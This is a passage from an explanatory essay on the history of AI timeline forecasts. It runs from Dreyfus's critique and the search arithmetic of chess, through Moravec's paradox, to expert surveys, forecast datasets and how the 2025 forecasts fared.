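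The difficulty is worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program that tried to check them all would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

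Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle problems with simple, explicit rules, but that significant progress on everyday language, ill-defined problems and complex games would need "computers of an entirely different sort". He thought researchers were near the limit of what digital computers could do. In the short run, he recommended that people and computers work together, much as Licklider had.

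Minsky's colleague Papert (1968) replied in a long and angry draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He pointed out that most people at the races don't know about the goldenrod either, so Dreyfus was asking machines to be superhuman. He complained that Dreyfus relied on an anthology of early papers and then declared that the field had stagnated. Papert compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on narrow problems and often couldn't fly. An outsider might mistake this specialisation for a lack of progress. His best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine a million times larger might do.

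Papert also answered Dreyfus's claim that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" by arranging for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost, then protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. The sentence may well have been true when he wrote it, but that doesn't save the argument he used it to support. Either Greenblatt's program was a significant development and the boundary had moved within about two years, or it wasn't and the boundary lay beyond the chess that most people play, in which case "near" meant very little.

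Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 paper expecting to dislike it, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with those methods. This reading is generous, because Papert quotes a later article in which Dreyfus says he is arguing against the digital computer itself, the only kind of all-purpose machine anyone knew how to design. Dreyfus was right that the founders were extrapolating too far, but he made a bold forecast of his own from the same few programs.

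### The arithmetic of search

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A program that examines every possible sequence of ten half-moves, five by each player, must consider 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. At 1,000 positions a second, a generous speed for a chess program around 1960, the search would take about 87,000 years.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work without changing the answer. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to a level game against the best reply. It then turns to move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen for nothing. The program can reject B without examining the other 34 replies. They can't make B better than A, because the opponent can choose the reply that wins the queen.

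The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always examines the best move first, a search of *d* half-moves with *b* moves per position reaches about 2*b*^(*d*/2) final positions instead of *b*^*d* (for an even *d*). For ten half-moves in chess, this is 2 × 35⁵, or about 10⁸. A program that examines the worst moves first saves nothing, and real programs fall somewhere in between.

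Even 10⁸ positions would take about 28 hours at 1,000 a second. In three minutes, a reasonable time for a tournament move, the program could examine 180,000 positions, enough to look three half-moves ahead without pruning. Perfect pruning would extend this to six half-moves, which is still only three moves by each player.

At 100 million positions a second, the ten half-moves would take about one second. This is 100,000 times as fast, or nearly 17 doublings. Licklider's group assumed in the early 1960s that speed would double every two years, which would have put the necessary speed about 33 years away, in the mid-1990s. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The dates agree partly by luck, since ten half-moves is an arbitrary choice and Deep Blue used specially built hardware. But forecasters could have done this calculation at the time, and it would have given a much better date than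 1967.

Simon and Newell hoped to avoid searching every chess move by finding rules that discarded most of them. But a rule that saves enough time will also discard some good moves. Most queen sacrifices are blunders, so a program should usually ignore them, but a few win the game. Newell once suggested looking for them occasionally at random. Dreyfus objected that the program should look for them when the position warrants it, and nobody knew how to write that rule.

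Dreyfus himself underestimated how quickly the number of possible lines of play grows. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With Papert's figure of seven legal moves per position, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ lines, which would take about 2,500 years to examine at a million per second.

The explosion is a good explanation for the late arrival of a computer chess champion and probably for the missing theorem. But its severity depends on the method as well as the problem. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* by heuristic search. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics, because it used a more direct procedure for that kind of logic. Since a better method can solve a problem that looked hopeless, optimists had some reason to discount a difficulty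 they had known about since Dartmouth. The explosion also explains little about Good's forecasts, because he wanted a parallel network to avoid long searches.

### What the founders thought was difficult

Many early AI researchers treated chess and logic as the core of intelligence. In a 1983 book quoted by Muehlhauser, Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck described the early researchers' faith that whoever understood great chess playing would understand human thought. They added that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional. Grudin blames the founders' training. Most were mathematicians, and logicians see ambiguity as a sign of error, whereas people deal with it all day.

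Perception and movement were much harder to automate than the founders expected. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it, so it feels hard. A forecaster who judges a task's difficulty by how hard it feels will therefore wrongly expect perception and movement to be easier to automate than abstract reasoning.

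*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares arithmetic with vision. People find it very hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. People can easily outline each cat in a photograph, but programs did not match them at this until the 2010s. Someone in 1955 who expected computers to match people at vision as soon as they did at arithmetic would have been wrong by about sixty years.

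The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is a general rule. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Few people discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or tasks that are hopeless for both. If researchers pay attention mainly to the surprising cases, those cases will seem like a law. Erdil makes a weaker claim, that difficulty for people is at best loosely related to difficulty for machines. This is enough to explain the founders' mistake, because they assumed the two were closely related.

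The idea that researchers misjudged which tasks were hard fits Minsky's 1967 forecast and MIT's summer vision project very well, but it can't be the full explanation. Simon's list of jobs for people and Good's remarks about babies show that both men had noticed how difficult ordinary skills were, yet both still gave early dates. Two AI researchers whom Dreyfus quotes, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, suspected that successes in problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns. They were right, but no one could work out from this how many decades perception would take. The paradox also doesn't explain why a computer became chess champion later than forecast, since chess was supposed to be easy for machines.

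### Too little computing power

In 1988 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He calculated the computing needed to reproduce the retina's image processing, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain. A decade later he raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion. The method is crude because nobody knows whether the rest of the brain works like the retina or how much of its activity a machine would need to copy.

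A fast computer of the 1960s carried out roughly a million operations a second, one ten-millionth of Moravec's lower figure. Closing that gap takes a little over 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a machine of the same price would have reached the lower figure around 2011 and the higher one around 2018. Moravec's projections of cheap computing have held up well. He forecast that 10 trillion operations a second would cost about $1,000 by the 2030s, which the writer Gwern calls "remarkably accurate". Gwern adds that until recently hardly anyone believed Moravec's claim that computing power would turn into intelligence.

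Training a modern system takes far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. A computer performing a million operations a second would take about 6 × 10¹¹ years to do this, more than forty times the age of the universe.

That is how much computation one successful method used, and the founders might have needed less with another. People are some evidence that a less demanding method exists. By Moravec's lower figure, a brain performs about 6 × 10²¹ operations in its first twenty years, not counting whatever evolution had already built in. That is roughly 1/3,000 of what GPT-4's training took, but the 1960s computer would still have needed 200 million years to do it. This comparison assumes that an intelligent machine must do about as much computation as a brain, yet a pocket calculator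 multiplies with vastly less. Wang's program is a small example of how much computation a better method can save.

Turing's forecast is a useful test because he stated how much storage he expected, about 125 megabytes. Ordinary personal computers had roughly that much memory by 2000, but no program yet played his imitation game as well as he had predicted. Either he had underestimated the computing power needed, or researchers lacked the necessary ideas, or both.

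Lack of computing power helps to explain why progress took longer than forecast in almost every row of the table. It explains why the forecasts were so early only when combined with the belief, already present in the Dartmouth proposal, that programs were the main obstacle. Shannon was more careful. In remarks from 1961 that Muehlhauser reproduces, he expected much smaller components within a decade but said that nobody could describe the brain in enough detail to copy it. Two years later he noted that simulated networks had at most a few thousand nerve cells, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion. He expected no spectacular results from these networks for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

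### Reasons to promise an early date

Researchers who need money, students or attention have a reason to say that success is close. The best evidence that this incentive affected AI is that Winston admitted to exaggeration in lean years. Moravec's memories of ARPA proposals also support this.

The dates in the table fit this explanation poorly. Simon announced his forecast to operations researchers, who were not paying for his work. Good did not run an AI laboratory. Licklider was arguing for interfaces and would have gained from a date later than 1980. Minsky published his 1967 forecast in a textbook, when ARPA was giving him more money than he could easily spend. If scarce funding produced early dates, they should have become more common in the mid-1970s, when ARPA became demanding, but they almost disappeared. Winston was probably describing inflated promises about particular projects,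 which are easier to get funded than a thinking machine.

Dreyfus's more serious accusation was that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent while their chess program lost its few games, and that Simon then published an article in 1962 which gave the impression that the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert found that the article described an experiment in which people followed rules to find winning combinations. Four months after it appeared, Newell's group called all the existing chess programs, including its own, "mediocre". Papert was defending a colleague, but the publications support him on this point. Simon was too optimistic, but he seems to have believed what he said.

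Exaggeration could also spread without anyone gaining much from it. In 1956 Minsky worked through rules for a geometry program by hand, trying to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The rules led to an elegant proof that compares the triangle with its mirror image. The sides and the angle between them match, so the two triangles are identical and the base angles are equal. According to Papert, people were soon saying that a computer had invented the proof. W. Ross Ashby, an expert on cybernetics who did not write AI programs, then credited the proof to Gelernter's machine and said that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

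Attention may have affected which forecasts are remembered more than what the forecasters predicted. A famous scientist who says "within twenty years" is more likely to be quoted decades later than one who says he doesn't know.

### Learning from data

The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are very large neural networks. Their knowledge of the world comes from training, not from rules written by programmers. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of connection strengths so that the network gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text and other data, and later at producing answers that earn a reward. These systems hold conversations, translate, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems.

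In a 1988 essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided early AI into two schools. The first, led by Simon and Newell, treated intelligence as problem solving and used logic. The second treated it as learning, used statistics and tried to simulate the interactions of neurons. Recent results strongly favour the second school. They don't prove that hand-written rules could never have worked, but decades of effort on expert systems and Cyc produced nothing as general as recent systems that learn.

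Minsky and Papert helped turn people away from neural networks. In a 1969 book they proved that simple networks could not do certain things, and according to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, funding soon dwindled to almost nothing. Papert had already written a memo dismissing as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, although today's networks do begin training with random connection strengths. But he was right in that memo that an intelligent system would have to be large, and more funding in 1970 could not have bought the computers that networks needed.

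The new systems count against Dreyfus just as much. They run on digital computers, which he had said could not do this kind of work. His 1965 paper also forecast what programs would be able to do and listed translation among the things beyond them, so that forecast was wrong even if the systems don't understand language as people do. He was much closer to the truth about the method. He correctly said that nobody could list every fact that might matter in a conversation, and the networks work without such a list because they learn from examples what usually matters.

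Heuristic search has survived too, in a form that neither Simon nor Dreyfus described. The strongest chess programs still look ahead through possible moves, but they judge positions with neural networks trained on millions of games. Some also use a network to pick out the few moves worth examining. Simon had expected programmers to get rules of thumb for these tasks by questioning grandmasters, and Dreyfus had thought that no digital computer could focus on the right part of the board.

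## What the record shows about expert timelines

People remember Simon, Good and Minsky partly for their boldness, so their failed forecasts may not reflect what most of their colleagues expected. It is also unclear how much a few failed forecasts from the 1960s should count against one made today. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by collecting old forecasts and checking newer ones against events.

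### Were the famous forecasters typical?

In June 1972 Donald Michie of Edinburgh and nine other men, including McCarthy, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie gave them a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. One question was when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult, on a scale from five to fifty years. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reports, from the conference's archives, that Michie reused the survey to poll 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI.

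Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected such machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, but the third's could still be right.

The middle answer falls in the 20-to-50-year group. If that group's expectations were spread evenly, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. But the form seems to have offered only five choices, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median as 50 years, which is longer than the 30 or 40 years typical of recent surveys. She also points out that 63 people answered Michie, whereas the main collection of published forecasts had only 11 others from before 1980.

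The poll shows that the timetable in *Life* was far from the common view around 1970. It can't show what researchers thought in 1957, because by 1972 the chess deadline had passed and most funding for machine translation had ended. It also gives little indication of how sure the respondents were, since Michie apparently didn't ask. They don't seem to have considered the subject absurd. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

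Shannon, who had helped to propose the Dartmouth workshop, is the best example of caution from the earlier period. In 1961 he described a friend's chart that arranged scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. The chart placed him "a little left of center", slightly towards the believers. Shannon agreed that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, though perhaps very slowly. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together.

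In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil in unproven ground, "with many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He thought the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arrived. He also warned that forecasts are often too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially.

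Muehlhauser, who quotes these remarks, considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight. But Shannon gave no date, so a collection of dated forecasts would leave him out. Other cautious researchers are probably missing from the record for the same reason.

 

### Ninety-five forecasts in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study the whole record. It uses a database, commissioned by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for machines with roughly human abilities.

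Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. Taking the midpoint works well for Good's "1994, plus or minus ten years", but for McCarthy's five to 500 years it would give 2229, a date McCarthy never suggested. Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder because they could mean a range or a final deadline, so Armstrong had to judge from the context.

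The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 forecasts they found that had already failed had a similar spread of predicted waiting times. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

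Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is a known amount of work, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. A manager can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasts based on computer speed treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala thought anyone making them needed to show that no new insight was necessary.

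A comparison of forecast dates with forecasters' life expectancies gave little support to the suspicion that forecasters choose a date just in time to save themselves from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of it.

### What was wrong with the comparison

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the forecast, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and several others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article,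 was among the "experts". Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by occupation. Among people working specifically on general-purpose AI, 54 per cent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 per cent fell more than 75 years ahead. The figures for other AI researchers were 27 and 23 per cent. Futurists resembled the first group, while people outside all these fields were much more pessimistic. The data therefore no longer support the claim that experts and laypeople give the same answers, but they don't show who was right, because most of the dates were still in the future.

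AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more careful version of the collection. The project removed duplicates, survey results entered as single forecasts, and forecasts that one person had repeated within ten years. These removals and some additions left 65 forecasts. The project also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the latest year by which a person thought AI less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they thought it more likely than not. Someone who says only that AI won't exist by 2080 gets only the first date.

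Only six of the dated forecasts in this version came from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter time to AI than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. The early forecasters who published dates were therefore probably unusually optimistic. However, the calculation assumes that the six forecasts were independent, and they may not have been, because the pioneers knew each other's work. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his view.

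People who volunteer a forecast may also differ from people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar groups and found that the surveys tended to give later dates, in some cases by about a decade. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* offers one reason. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will put it in their books, while the others may not mention it. Surveys avoid this problem, but they are still subject to another bias because people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to join the field, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes.

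Muehlhauser's more basic objection was that the collection came from a few small circles. Of the 65 forecasts, he counted only five by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", but that would make 75, so the 29 is probably a slip for 19. Nineteen is 29 per cent of 65, which would leave 71 per cent for the three named groups, and he says they cover about 70 per cent. By comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, including those in surveys.

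*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases closely, including the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism of AI and the forecasts in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong's summary was that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that all kinds of predictions need more uncertainty. Case studies can show how an argument went wrong, but they are less useful for estimating how often experts go wrong, because cautious forecasts rarely become famous enough to be chosen.

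### Do old failures count against new forecasts?

The argument for discounting today's forecasts is that intelligent people who knew the field well were once convinced that human-level machines were a few decades away, and they were wrong. Today's experts may be just as convinced, but they too have had no chance to learn from seeing such a forecast come true, so their confidence alone is weak evidence.

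How weak the evidence is depends partly on how many independent failures there were. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's chance from its past frequency, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after *n* failures and no successes. That is about 6 per cent with Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failed forecasts, 14 per cent with five independent failures, and 20 per cent with three. The lower counts are more realistic because I. J. Good made several of the early forecasts, so they were not all independent. Using the rule also means treating a forecast made today as the same kind of attempt as one made in 1962, which is disputed.

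Until a human-level machine exists, events can prove a forecast too early but not too late. If such a machine arrived in 2040, every forecast of an earlier year would have failed, however well reasoned, but a forecast of 2100 could not be proven wrong until 2040. Any forecasts that have failed so far must therefore have been too early, so the record doesn't prove that experts always err in that direction.

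Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed forecasts with all forecasts has a similar flaw, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up half the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set. If the two sets look alike, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

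More worryingly for today's experts, AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. People who keep saying "25 years" as time passes may not be using any information about the world, but they aren't necessarily being irrational. Someone who gives AI a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, will always expect an even chance of seeing it within about 23 years, and can consistently repeat that forecast for decades.

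Forecasters' evidence has also changed. Simon and Newell extrapolated from a handful of programs, and Good from a theory of the brain. Forecasters now have years of measurements of how models perform on fixed tests and how much computation was used to train them. These measurements make some forecasts easier to check, but forecasters can still commit the first-step fallacy, because rapid progress on tests may stop before models can do everything an adult can.

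### When experts expected too little

Surveys about particular tasks are a better test of expert judgement because some of the tasks have since been done. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had expected the essay in 2023, the year he judged that machines managed it. Machines had still not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, although the experts had been 90 per cent sure they would by then. They had also not folded laundry as well as people, which the experts had expected by about 2021.

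Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the time they did. Well-judged forecasts of 32 milestones would produce about three such surprises on average. The milestones weren't independent, however, since ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released about three months after the survey, reached five of them at once. The experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also expected machines to match a World Series of Poker winner in 2027, although by Alexander's grading a program had done so in 2019.

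Alexander suspects that many of the experts chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years. It would have slipped by six if the experts had always given the same waiting time, and not at all if they had held to fixed dates. On this account, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the waiting time it usually gave for moderately hard tasks happened to be about right.

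People who specialise in forecasting also had trouble. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website that combines and scores people's forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts narrowly beat chance. They were not biased overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, and overestimated growth in supercomputing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI, since many leading supercomputers mainly run scientific simulations.

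Longer-range forecasts on Metaculus swung widely. The expected date for a moderately demanding form of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, then about 15 years later, then earlier again in 2022. Alexander remarks that if the 2023 estimate was right, the one from three years before was 25 years off.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed people on their forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media account. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

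| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
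| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores for software to 71.7 per cent and for mathematics to 24 per cent while the survey was open.)

These forecasters expected extremely fast progress, and progress on most of the tests was that fast. They somewhat overestimated progress on software problems and greatly underestimated it on cybersecurity. Some had reasoned that companies wouldn't want to publish high hacking scores. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did.

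Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from the right figure and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Respondents also greatly overestimated how much more worried the public would become about technology.

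People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the next year's test results about as well overall as people who expected it later, so good scores on those forecasts didn't show whose long-term timeline was better. Epoch AI notes that some researchers expect rapid progress on benchmarks but still think human-level machines are decades away, because real work is much messier than the tests.

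Dylan Matthews criticised the attention given to AI risk in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss people who expected AI to transform society, and that he now trusts their forecasts much more. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came third and fourteenth in the 2025 survey, and a 2024 essay that projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, when actual investment was on track for $650–700 billion.

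Matthews acknowledges that he works for a funder of AI safety research. It is also easier to identify a good forecaster after the results are in. He mentions one group that did badly, the Extropians, whose mailing list many of the futurists in Muehlhauser's collection had used. Still, his change of mind is a fair response to the evidence. A forecast can be right even if it sounds wild and comes from a small community, and in 2015 he had treated those features as almost enough to reject it.

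Together, the recent results are a reason to widen forecasts in both directions. Alexander warns that people often use uncertainty selectively. People who hope AI is far off cite the hype of the 1960s to move the date later, while those who think it is close cite 2022 to move it earlier. If an expert expects human-level machines in 2035, the record supports giving substantial probability to dates well before and well after that year, but it doesn't support adding a fixed number of years.

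### Making a forecast worth having

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When the question was about every occupation and followed a list of particular jobs, the answer was 2138, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. A forecaster should therefore say which tasks count, whether they include physical work, and who will decide whether a machine has done them. It also helps to avoid definitions that somebody else can withdraw. Nobody could score the 2025 survey's question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, because the company dropped the category in April.

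Forecasters who disagree about the long run should look for nearer events they also disagree about. Benchmark scores did little to settle the disagreement in 2025. People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher scores than people with longer ones, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The amount of paid work machines do without help might be a better test.

Good never gave a probability for his range, and a range is useful only with one. If he had made many forecasts with 90 per cent ranges, others could have counted how often the outcome fell outside them.

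The reasons behind a date can be more useful than the date. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford enough computing to train a machine comparable to the human brain. Her model gave a median of 2052 for AI that could do everything people can. Two years later she moved her estimate to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the price of computing and partly because language models had impressed her. Although twelve years is a large change, a critic can see which assumptions changed and dispute each one. By contrast, 22 of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts for 2025 were too vague for Epoch AI to tell which measure of revenue they had used.

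A plan that depends on one date is fragile, however carefully the date was chosen. Licklider's proposal made sense whether the wait was ten years or 500, but Michie's group at Lake Como put off doing anything until machines were more capable. The group had already listed several dangers, including people losing control of systems too complex to understand, political leaders using machines for surveillance and coercion, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Powell thinks their claim that it was too early to act was disingenuous and partly motivated by worries about funding.

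Some of those dangers didn't require human-level machines, so the group could have started working on them regardless of when its members expected such machines to arrive. Waiting for experts to agree that a machine is close is also risky, since in 2022 they expected to wait years for abilities that arrived within months. A government or laboratory can instead decide in advance what it will do when a machine passes a particular test, and prepare for that whether it happens in two years or thirty.
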